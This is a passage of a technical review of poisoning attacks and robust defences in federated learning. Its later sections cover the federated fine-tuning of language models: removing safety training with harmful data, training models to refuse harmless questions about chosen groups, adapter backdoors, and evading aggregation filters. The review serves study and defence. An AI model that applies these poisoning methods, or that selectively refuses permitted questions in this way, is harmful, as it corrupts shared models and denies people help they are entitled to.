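Their experiments also show that robust rules can fail in such a network without any attacker. One group held only the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the first group's averaged model reached only 50% accuracy, because the one update from the other group looked like an outlier. ClippedGossip learned as quickly as plain gossip. In better-connected networks with nine or ten honest clients and two attackers, it was consistently the best defence they tested, followed by the geometric median.

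*Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, a 2024 paper by other researchers, introduces related clipping rules and reports tight convergence results for its EdgeClippedGossip method.

### An attack on agreement

He and colleagues also designed Dissensus, an attack on networks without a server, meant to keep honest clients' models from converging. The attacker calculates how a client's honest neighbours would change its model, then sends the client a model that cancels or reverses that change.

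Suppose a client with three neighbours holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold 4 and 2, and it averages its own value with its neighbours' values, giving each a weight of one quarter. The honest neighbours' values alone would move it to 1.5. If the malicious neighbour sends −6, the client stays at 0, and if it sends −12, the client moves to −1.5, away from the honest neighbours. The attacker repeats this calculation for each victim, so it has to know the models of each victim's honest neighbours.

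Clipping limits this attack but does not stop it when δ is large. In the network with two groups, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell sharply as the attackers' share grew. Averaging all honest models eventually gave a worse model than averaging within each group, which suggests the groups had converged to different solutions.

### Exchanging several times per round

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that decentralised learning with Byzantine clients is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement, in which honest clients have to reach nearly the same vector, close to the average of the vectors they started with. Any limit on solving one problem therefore also applies to the other.

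When messages arrive on time, one algorithm requires n ≥ 4f + 1 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, and another requires n ≥ 2f + 1. With 20 clients, they tolerate four and nine malicious ones, respectively. The one based on minimum-diameter averaging looks for the most tightly grouped subset of vectors. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of vectors when f is a fixed fraction of them.

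Later researchers test a version called LEARN, which uses the trimmed mean. In round t, clients exchange and combine their updates ⌈log₂ t⌉ times and then exchange their models once, so round 1,000 involves ten exchanges of updates and one of models. LEARN also requires a link between every pair of clients, which gives up much of the advantage of a sparse network.

### Accepting only similar models

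Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose BALANCE, which needs one exchange per round and no estimate of the number of attackers. With the settings they used, client i accepts a neighbour's model only if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ θ · e^(−t/T) · ‖wᵢ‖

T is the total number of rounds, and θ was 0.3, so a client whose model has length 10 accepts models up to 3 away at the start and 1.1 away at the end. It averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own model, which gets a weight α of 0.5.

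The convergence theorem assumes identically distributed data and connected honest clients. For each honest client, it bounds the average squared gradient over training by

2(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4θρψ(1 − α)/η

where ℓ₀ and ℓ* are the initial and lowest loss, L measures smoothness, η is the client's learning rate, σ² the gradient noise, and ρ and ψ the greatest lengths of the gradient and the model. The last term is the cost of accepting neighbours' models. With the MNIST settings it comes to 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient can't exceed ρ² anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless every model is less than a two-thousandth as long as the longest gradient. The term disappears if α = 1, when a client ignores its neighbours, so the theorem gives no reason to cooperate.

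Cooperation helped in the experiments. Clients training alone on MNIST had an error of up to 29%, compared with 10% under BALANCE. The data was divided very unevenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious, and each client had ten neighbours. The table gives the error of the worst-off honest client. The adaptive attacker knew BALANCE's rule and every honest model.

| Rule | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack | Attack adapted to BALANCE | Dissensus |
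|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Median | 14% | 63% | 66% | 87% |
| Krum | 10% | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| LEARN | 10% | 57% | 44% | 69% |
| ClippedGossip | 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |

The comparison is probably unfair to two of the rules. LEARN's guarantee does not apply when clients are linked to only ten of the other 19. Fang, Zhang and colleagues describe ClippedGossip as limiting the length of each received model to that of the client's own model, whereas He and colleagues clip the difference between the two models. If the tests followed the first description, an attacker could send a client its own model with the sign reversed, and the rule would not clip it.

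BALANCE passed every test, but none included an attack that pushes in one direction throughout training, such as PoisonedFL. An attacker could send each neighbour a model just inside that neighbour's acceptance limit. If two of the ten models a client accepts deviate from its own in the same direction by 30% of its model's length, they move the client's model by 3% of that length in one round. Honest neighbours would not pull the model back much if the attacker were also pushing their models in that direction.

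### Updates that arrive late

In asynchronous learning, the server changes the global model whenever an update arrives, so fast clients do not have to wait for slow ones. A semi-asynchronous server buffers updates and combines them at regular intervals or when the buffer is full. In both cases, a client may have trained on an old version of the global model. An update's staleness is the number of versions it is behind, and servers usually give staler updates less weight.

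A fully asynchronous server applies each update as it arrives, so it has no other updates to compare it with or include in a median. Honest updates also differ more, because clients start from different versions of the model. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and clients take one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. A slow client that started when w was 4 sends −0.4. If w has since fallen to 0.5, a client starting now would send −0.05, which is one eighth as large. A strict filter on update length would reject the slow client's honest update.

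The number of malicious clients also matters less than how often they report, because a few fast clients can send more updates than many slow ones. *Zeno++* (2019) notes that limiting the number of Byzantine clients is meaningless in fully asynchronous training.

Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues published in 2018, was the first defence for learning without synchronised rounds. The server divides the size of the change in a client's gradient since its last report by the size of the change in the model over the same period. It rejects the gradient if this ratio is high compared with other clients' recent ratios. Kardam also limits how many gradients in a row one client can supply. It works only if fewer than a third of clients are malicious.

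The ratio cannot detect a client that always reverses the sign of its honest gradient, since the reversed gradient changes by exactly as much as the honest one. Kardam failed to converge in tests with reversed gradients in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), and it rejected roughly the same proportion of honest gradients as malicious ones. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) also concludes that Kardam cannot resist malicious attacks because its threat model is too weak. The 2020 paper's method groups clients into buffers and applies a robust rule to the buffers' averages, which gives the server several inputs to compare.

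Zeno++ judges each gradient by its expected effect. The server uses its own clean data to estimate how much the loss would fall if it applied the gradient, subtracts a penalty for the gradient's length, and rejects it if the score is too low. It can therefore accept updates from anonymous clients, however many are malicious and however old the updates are. AFLGuard, a 2022 defence, instead compares each update Δᵢ with an update Δ₀ that the server computes from clean data, and accepts it if

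‖Δᵢ − Δ₀‖ ≤ λ‖Δ₀‖

Suppose Δ₀ is (2, 0) and λ is 1.5, so the server accepts only updates within a distance of 3 from Δ₀. It rejects an honest but stale update of (6, 0), which is 4 away, and accepts a malicious update of (−0.9, 0), which is 2.9 away and points in the opposite direction to Δ₀. Raising λ to admit more stale updates also lets the attacker send updates farther from Δ₀.

Like FLTrust, both defences fail if the clean data do not represent the clients' data. Two later methods try to work without clean data. Catalyst, from *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024), adapts the clustering steps of FLAME. *SecureAFL* (2026) estimates the updates of clients that have not reported, so that the server can apply a rule such as the median to a full set of updates.

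### PoiSAFL

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, turned the tolerance for stale updates into an attack on semi-asynchronous learning. The attacker controls some clients but sees no honest client's data or model and does not know the defence. It keeps an old model from one of its fastest clients as an example of the most outdated model that the server would normally receive. This sets the limits for its malicious models, which it makes in three modules:

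1. Anti-training produces a "seed" model that misclassifies as many examples as possible.
2. Distillation trains each client's malicious model to imitate the seed while still predicting enough correct labels to keep its loss close to that of a stale honest model. Its predictions also remain confident, as an honestly trained model's usually are.
3. Scaling brings the malicious model no further from the global model than a stale honest model would be. If this makes the loss too high, the attacker returns to distillation.

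Pang and colleagues simulated 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, with a new global model every time unit. Honest clients took between one and six units to train. Of the eight defences tested, the median, the trimmed mean, norm-bounding, FLARE and AFLGuard compare updates or models. LFR checks for updates that raise the loss, Efilter for uncertain predictions, and Sageflow for both. AFLGuard, LFR, Efilter and Sageflow had clean data on the server. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the new attack and under the most damaging of six older attacks. The Fashion-MNIST data were unevenly divided among clients and the CIFAR-10 data evenly.

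| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, best older attack | Fashion-MNIST, PoiSAFL | CIFAR-10, best older attack | CIFAR-10, PoiSAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.2 | 65.8 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.2 | 22.3 | 18.1 | 31.5 |
| Norm-bounding | 0.5 | 78.5 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| FLARE | 19.9 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| AFLGuard | 1.6 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| LFR | 1.7 | 51.2 | 18.7 | 30.1 |
| Efilter | 17.8 | 77.9 | 8.6 | 35.6 |
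| Sageflow | 1.6 | 60.9 | 1.1 | 17.2 |

PoiSAFL did more damage than the older attacks in every case except under FLARE on CIFAR-10. FLARE compares only the network's second-to-last layer, which the attack does not control separately. An attacker that knew which defence was in use could skip the PoiSAFL modules it did not need. This increased the damage, which reached 65 points under FLARE on CIFAR-10, while AFLGuard limited it to 25 points on the same dataset.

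Much of PoiSAFL's advantage over the older attacks probably comes from speed. Its malicious clients report in every round, while those in the older attacks worked at their assigned speeds. If the 48 honest clients' speeds are spread evenly, about 20 of them report in a typical round, so the 12 malicious clients supply about 38% of the updates. If the server weights updates in inverse proportion to staleness, the malicious clients' share of the total weight rises to about half, because their updates are always the freshest. A federation with 20% malicious clients can therefore come close to the breakdown point of the median. The comparison does not show how the older attacks would do if their clients were equally fast.

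The attack was also stronger when clients' speeds differed more, since the oldest honest models were then further from the current one. Pang and colleagues suggest that the server could use a random subset of the updates at each level of staleness, but this might reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. They write that no earlier defence was designed for semi-asynchronous learning. *FedHAN*, published the same year (2025), proposes a defence that also tries to repair the global model after an attack.

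## Malicious clients in the federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models small enough for every client to train in full. A language model with billions of weights is too large to send back and forth each round, so organisations that want to train one together fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. In federated instruction tuning, the data are instructions paired with good responses. Some pairs teach safety, for example by matching a request for help making a bomb with a refusal.

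### What the clients send

Clients usually fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the client trains a matrix A with d rows and r columns and a matrix B with r rows and k columns. The model then uses

W + AB

The rank r is small, often between 8 and 32. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while A and B with r = 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total. The server averages the clients' adapters and sends out the result for the next round.

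*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of 3.41 million numbers for a model with about eight billion weights. Federated systems can easily transmit adapters of that size, but each client still needs the whole model in memory. Training took 20.6 gigabytes of graphics memory even with the original weights compressed, so the method suits companies and hospitals better than phones.

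Adapters can be unsafe despite their small size. People also share them on public websites, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in them.

### Training on harmful answers

In the simplest attack, data poisoning, malicious clients follow the training procedure but train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on Llama2-7B in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Three of the ten clients were malicious, each client had 500 examples, and the server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds.

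The honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The malicious clients trained on either unsafe examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or examples generated by another language model. The table gives two safety scores for models whose honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat. Both measure the percentage of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests. One is based on whether a response contains set phrases such as apologies, and the other on ratings from MD-Judge, a language model trained to judge safety.

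| Method | BeaverTails attack, phrases | BeaverTails attack, MD-Judge | Generated attack, phrases | Generated attack, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 83 | 66 | 83 | 66 |
| Plain average | 50 | 26 | 43 | 11 |
| Median | 49 | 24 | 48 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 46 | 26 | 42 | 10 |
| Krum | 55 | 28 | 50 | 17 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 56 | 25 | 49 | 12 |
| FoolsGold | 47 | 25 | 42 | 12 |
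| Server repair, outside model's data | 77 | 84 | 78 | 83 |

The attack hardly changed scores for ordinary helpfulness. It also worked with 50 and 100 clients when 30% were malicious, and with 100 clients the MD-Judge score fell from 55 to 9.

Ye and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of the model, so its safety behaviour depended largely on training by the honest clients. Their experiments therefore show mainly that a minority of malicious clients can cancel the effect of this training, which is easier than removing safety training from a finished assistant.

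A few examples can have a large effect in either direction. In similar experiments, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) found that replacing 15 of each honest client's 500 examples (3%) with safety examples raised the MD-Judge score from 38.5 to 95.

### Why robust rules helped so little

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of robust aggregation to the fact that honest clients train the model to answer ordinary questions fully and directly, while malicious clients train it to answer harmful ones the same way. When they compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the malicious updates did not form a separate group. Krum gave no weight to two honest clients. As with attacks designed to pass a robust rule, the server cannot exclude malicious updates that look normal without also excluding honest ones.

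The test was also unusually hard for the robust rules. With three updates per round, Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n fails if even one client is malicious. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three at random each round, 71% of rounds include at least one malicious client. In 18% of rounds, most of the chosen clients are malicious, which defeats the median too.

Tao and colleagues also tested Divide-and-Conquer on Qwen2.5-7B with the same numbers of clients. Under the BeaverTails attack, it raised the model's MD-Judge score from 44 to 67, whereas it raised Llama3.1-8B's score only from 15 to 17. Qwen2.5-7B scored 96 without malicious clients, so even there the rule undid less than half the damage. How well a robust rule protects safety training therefore seems to depend on the model.

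### Repairing the model afterwards

Ye and colleagues proposed that the server leave the aggregation alone and repair the finished model. The server

1. asks a language model to write harmful and ordinary questions;
2. asks it to answer them, with a reminder to respond safely to the harmful ones;
3. fine-tunes the combined adapter on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps.

The examples can come from an outside model, the damaged model itself, or an existing dataset. Under the BeaverTails attack, the MD-Judge score rose to 84 with examples from an outside model, higher than without any attack. It reached 73 with the damaged model's own examples, though helpfulness fell slightly, and only 44 with examples from an existing dataset.

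The repair is compatible with secure aggregation because it does not need to identify malicious clients or see individual updates. However, the server has to anticipate the kind of harm. In the generated-data attack, the attacker and the server used the same harmful questions, which favoured the repair. The similar result against BeaverTails suggests that this overlap was not essential. But in both cases, the repair and the safety test targeted the same general behaviour, refusing harmful requests. A server would have trouble writing suitable examples if it did not know which harmless topics an attacker had chosen.

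### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

Al Mamun and colleagues designed an attack that trains a model to refuse questions about a chosen group or topic while answering similar questions about others. Their targets included men, lawyers and the US Democratic Party. The model remains helpful in general and still refuses harmful requests, so ordinary safety tests do not reveal the attack.

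They first tested the attack without federated learning, by poisoning the data for a single adapter. With 1% of the data poisoned, a system that summarised and assessed CVs rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, compared with 2% when the same CVs named other universities. Further fine-tuning on unrelated data weakened this effect but did not remove it.

In the federated experiments, ten clients fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 30 rounds, and all of them took part in every round. Al Mamun and colleagues compared two attacks. In data poisoning, malicious clients trained normally on examples of refusals. In model poisoning, they also changed the loss function to give the target topic more weight.

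The researchers varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%. At 10%, the global model refused an average of 59% of questions about the target topics under data poisoning and 66% under model poisoning. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics in both cases. Answer rates for the target and comparison groups differed by about 49 percentage points under data poisoning and 60 under model poisoning. Results for shares below 10% are hard to interpret, because one malicious client among ten is already 10%, and the researchers do not explain how they obtained smaller shares.

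They then tested four defences with two malicious clients out of ten and the Democratic Party as the target. FreqFed, a robust aggregation rule, compares the frequency patterns of updates and keeps the majority group. Mesas applies several statistical tests, and AlignIns checks the direction of each update against the previous round's combined update. The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

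| Defence | Data poisoning, target topic | Data poisoning, other topics | Model poisoning, target topic | Model poisoning, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 13 | 98 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 | 11 | 96 | 2 |
| FreqFed | 94 | 10 | 97 | 3 |
| Mesas | 93 | 8.5 | 96 | 5 |
| AlignIns | 91 | 7 | 94 | 4 |

Multi-Krum was within its theoretical limit here, so its failure is better evidence against robust rules than the tests with three updates per round. Changing the loss function added few refusals on the target topic but made the attack more precise by greatly reducing refusals elsewhere. Each test set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points between defences may be due to chance.

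### Why refusals leave a small trace

A safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker only has to make refusals more likely in certain cases. Al Mamun and colleagues quantify this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants to raise this to α, the smallest possible change in its distribution of responses is

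α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Suppose α is 0.9. If the model already refuses the question 1% of the time, the formula gives a change of 3.8. If the attacker instead wants a kind of answer that the model gives 0.01% of the time, the change is 8.0.

The argument assumes that refusals are more likely than the new answer at the start. It also concerns the model's responses, and a small change in responses does not guarantee a small change in weights. The measurements still support it. In tests with Multi-Krum, adapters that taught refusals were closer to the previous global adapter than both honest clients' adapters and adapters that taught harmful answers. A filter that discards unusually distant updates would therefore be more likely to discard an honest client's update than one that teaches refusals.

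Al Mamun and colleagues also report that existing defences detected attacks in which a trigger phrase made the model answer harmful requests. Ye and colleagues found instead that updates from harmful data blend in with honest ones, possibly because their attack used no trigger. The honest clients' data may also contribute to the difference. Al Mamun and colleagues gave all honest clients the same mixture of instructions and safety examples, while Ye and colleagues' comparison used honest clients with three different datasets, which would make the honest clients' updates more varied.

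### Attacking the two halves of an adapter

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that requires control over the update itself. Many federated systems check and average the matrices A and B separately, although the model's behaviour depends on their product.

Suppose A and B are single numbers. One honest client sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1, so both products are 1. A malicious client sends A = 1 and B = −1. Each number matches one that an honest client sent, but the product is −1. Real honest clients start each round from the same adapter and would not differ this much, but large matrices have the same weakness. In the attack, called gradient assembly poisoning, each malicious client looks for matrices that look normal separately but have a harmful product. The malicious clients do not have to coordinate or see anyone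 else's data.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA models with up to 33 billion weights. The attack made the models' text worse but kept it fluent. On the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 0.83 to 0.71. On ChatGLM-6B, grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3 on the researchers' measure. The researchers tested the quality and bias of the text, so their results do not show that the attack can remove safety training.

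Dong and colleagues call the weakness irreducible, but they also acknowledge that a server could examine the product AB. This would take little computation, because the product's length can be computed from two small r × r matrices, AᵀA and BBᵀ. The server would also have to average the products, because if it averages A and B separately, a malicious A still multiplies the honest clients' Bs. With both changes, the server would check the same quantity it applies, but it would not stop an attacker whose product also looks normal.

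### A classifier for adapters

*Safe-FedLLM* is a defence that uses a linear classifier to detect malicious adapters. Before federated training begins, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and records how their adapters change. It then trains the classifier on the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer, scaled to the same length so that only their direction matters. During federated training, the classifier estimates the probability that each client is malicious, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. If nearly all the clients in a round look suspicious, the server skips the round.

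Tao and colleagues tested three versions:

- The step-level version checks the adapter after every local training step and keeps a running record for each client.
- The client-level version checks only the final adapter and averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter from a fixed starting point, which the server uses only for detection.

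In the shadow-level version, a client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of its steps that the classifier flags. A client with two of ten steps flagged keeps 21% of its normal weight.

The table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious clients out of ten, using LMSYS-Chat for honest clients and BeaverTails for malicious ones.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no malicious clients | 76 | 96 |
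| Plain average | 15 | 44 |
| Multi-Krum | 21 | 59 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 17 | 67 |
| FLAME | 18 | 61 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step-level | 76 | 58 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client-level | 66 | 57 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow-level | 77 | 97 |

The shadow-level version restored safety on both models, and on Llama3.1-8B it did so even when half the clients were malicious. It added about 3% to training time but doubled the memory needed. The other two versions did worse than Divide-and-Conquer on Qwen in this test, though they beat all the older rules when the malicious data came from another language model.

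These results are consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that malicious updates form no visible group, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can find a difference too small to affect the overall distance or angle between updates. But the server has to know in advance what kind of attack to expect. Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on different examples from the same datasets the simulated clients used, and did not test it on other attacks, such as selective refusal.

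They also did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The best version relies on the client to train the second adapter, so a model poisoner could train it on harmless data and send a harmful main adapter. The client-level version avoids this problem because it checks the adapter that the server uses. But it examines only the first layer, so an attacker might be able to confine the harmful changes to later layers.

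Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that clients must start from the same random adapter used in the simulation, and that each new model may need its own classifier. The classifier becomes less accurate as training changes the global model, so the step-level and client-level versions stop updating their classifications after 20 rounds.

### Filtering data on the client

Clients can also damage a model's safety training by accident, because the private chats and emails they train on may contain abuse or dangerous advice. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters such data with a classifier of 25 million weights, trained to imitate a much larger safety model and small enough to run on a client's device. When the classifier flags a request, the client trains the language model to prefer a standard refusal over the original response.

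The filter was tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Ten clients took part, two per round, and 40% of the training prompts were harmful. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 10.8% to 30.8%, but only to 14.0% with the filter. When the flagged examples were only removed, the share was 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse them.

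The filter did not fully restore the model. On a test of truthfulness, the model scored 45.8% when fine-tuned on clean data, 33.9% when fine-tuned on contaminated data and 38.9% with the filter. Even with the filter, the model remained easy to trick with more elaborate prompts. One automated method of rewriting harmful requests succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 67% on the original model.

Unlike Safe-FedLLM, FedDetox does not check what clients send. A malicious client can switch the filter off, so the defence is useful only when clients want to train a safe model.

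### Models, judges and deployment

The evidence on lost safety training comes mainly from models with seven or eight billion weights. Dong and colleagues tested models with up to 33 billion but measured a different kind of damage. Most of the experiments used ten clients, and only Ye and colleagues reported results for 50 and 100. In those larger tests, 30% of the clients were malicious, which would be a large conspiracy among organisations that know one another.

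Safety scores depend on how safety is measured. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on WildChat without malicious clients scored 79% on a test that looks for refusal phrases and 43% with MD-Judge. The phrase test can count a harmless answer as unsafe because it contains no refusal, and a language model acting as judge also makes mistakes. Both scores fell sharply under attack, so the drop is more reliable than the exact percentages.

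All the federated experiments were simulations. Ye and colleagues cite software such as FATE-LLM and NVIDIA FLARE as evidence that companies are interested in this kind of training. The software shows that organisations have the tools for it, but not that any has deployed a model trained this way.

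## Measured strength of attacks under benchmark and deployment conditions

If 0.1% of a million phones are malicious and the server draws 100 phones at random for each round, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious phone is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. About one round in 215 includes two or more. Researchers have tested many attacks with 20% of clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. Some researchers assume 25%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues point out would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations.

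Other attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in each round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that selects ten of 100 clients at random. The attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 for at least four of the ten to be malicious in 99% of rounds.

They also argue that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance of happening, since 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. But this is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server selects at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so five times in a row is 13%.

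The table applies the same arithmetic to several experiments.

| Experiment | Clients per round | Malicious share | Malicious clients in an average round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 50 of 34,000 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 1–10% | 0.1–1 | 10–67% |
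| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 1 | 67% |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | 30 of 3,550 | 10% | 3 | 96% |
| Fang and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 20% | 20 | 100% |

Sampling more clients per round puts malicious clients in more rounds but doesn't raise their expected share of each round. If 0.01% of all phones are malicious and each round samples 5,000 phones, 39% of rounds include at least one malicious phone, usually only one of the 5,000.

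### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, sorted untargeted attacks by what the attacker controls, whether it sees the global model and whether it can adapt during training. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic for phones:

- A data poisoner corrupts the data on its devices once, before training, and never sees the global model. It might control up to 0.1% of clients.
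- A model poisoner breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and adjusts its updates as training proceeds. It might control up to 0.01%.

They reject the other six as impossible or pointless. For example, an attacker who already has access to the global model has no reason to limit itself to corrupting data.

The limit on the share of clients a model poisoner could control is based on the cost of compromising them. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their operating systems, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would also have to avoid detection by anti-malware services and pay engineers to maintain the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the attacker could earn more from advertising fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's company might control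 a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too.

Judged only by the price of the phones, the argument is strong for very large apps and weak for smaller ones. If a billion phones take part, 0.01% of them is 100,000 phones, which cost $2.5 million. If a million take part, it is 100 phones, which cost $2,500.

The two percentages are judgements that Shejwalkar and colleagues based on surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop in 2020, not on counts of compromised devices. Both this group and Chen and colleagues measured attacks in simulations, and neither documents a poisoning attack on a deployed system.

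### Accuracy with a few malicious phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened both data poisoning and model poisoning attacks before testing them. Their data poisoning attack flips labels and varies the number of flipped examples, because training on more of them produces a larger and more harmful update. Their model poisoning attack trains the global model to increase its error, then scales the resulting update to do the most damage under the server's aggregation rule. Plain averaging doesn't filter updates, so against it the attack multiplies the update by a number as large as 10²⁰.

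The study simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on the purchase data, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging reported in the paper's introduction.

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
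| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about two points from model poisoning and five from data poisoning. The paper does not reconcile them, so the damage on FEMNIST is uncertain by several points. For CIFAR-10, the 0.01% makes sense only as the probability that a selected client is malicious, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

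The small losses depend on how Shejwalkar and colleagues measured them. They compared the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, with and without the attack, so if an attack ruins the model in round 300, its accuracy in round 299 still counts. Under plain averaging, one update multiplied by 10²⁰ ruins the model, and they note elsewhere that learning stops as soon as the server selects a client that sends one.

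In the FEMNIST experiment, a malicious client is sampled about once in 200 rounds, so about nine in ten runs of 500 rounds include at least one. An operator would almost certainly notice the collapse and could restore the last good model, but would have to do so repeatedly. These results therefore show that sampling delays the damage to a plain average, but not that the average withstands it.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most losses were below one point. In a longer test, 0.1% of clients poisoned their updates throughout 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm-bounding.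 Unlike the later PoisonedFL, none of these attacks pushed the model in the same direction throughout training, so the long test may understate the danger of a slow, consistent attack.

Norm-bounding also takes much less computation than rules that compare clients' updates. With 5,000 updates in a round, Multi-Krum measures 12.5 million distances, while norm-bounding measures 5,000 lengths. Its protection compared well with that of the more elaborate rules. With 10% of clients malicious on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding did.

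Limiting the number of examples each client may train on was enough to defend against data poisoning. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1% of clients malicious, the loss of accuracy was negligible under every aggregation rule tested, including plain averaging, even when each malicious client held 1,000 times as many examples as the average honest client.

### Fake clients, small federations and backdoors

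Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake clients out. They cite a news report that Facebook closed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that a provider whose attackers can run millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that operators have followed it.

Fake clients remove most of the costs in the earlier calculation, because the attacker can simulate them on a laptop instead of buying or breaking into phones. Cao and Gong's MPAF attack (2022) uses fake clients, and *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) also examines them. To make up a fifth of all clients, an attacker would have to add 250,000 fake clients to a federation of a million honest ones, but only 2,500 to a federation of 10,000 honest clients.

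Percentages such as 0.01% also don't apply to a cross-silo federation of ten members, where one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested cross-silo federations only with 50 organisations, and only for data poisoning by the organisations' customers. They either spread the malicious customers evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few, and neither arrangement harmed the global model, even with plain averaging. When the malicious customers were concentrated, the many honest organisations diluted the few bad ones. A federation of four hospitals would dilute a bad member much less, and the experiment did not include an organisation that rewrites its own updates.

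The study's most important omission is backdoors, as it covers only untargeted attacks. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. A share of malicious clients that barely affects general accuracy may be enough to do so. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement with 0.01% of users gave a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%.

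### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied settings with few attackers among many clients. FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, instead covers the case where every client takes part in every round. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two ways of dividing the data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients send a single gradient per round in one training method and take several local steps in the other.

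The next table gives the model's accuracy under each model-poisoning attack, averaged over all the defences and settings.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6% | 70.1% |
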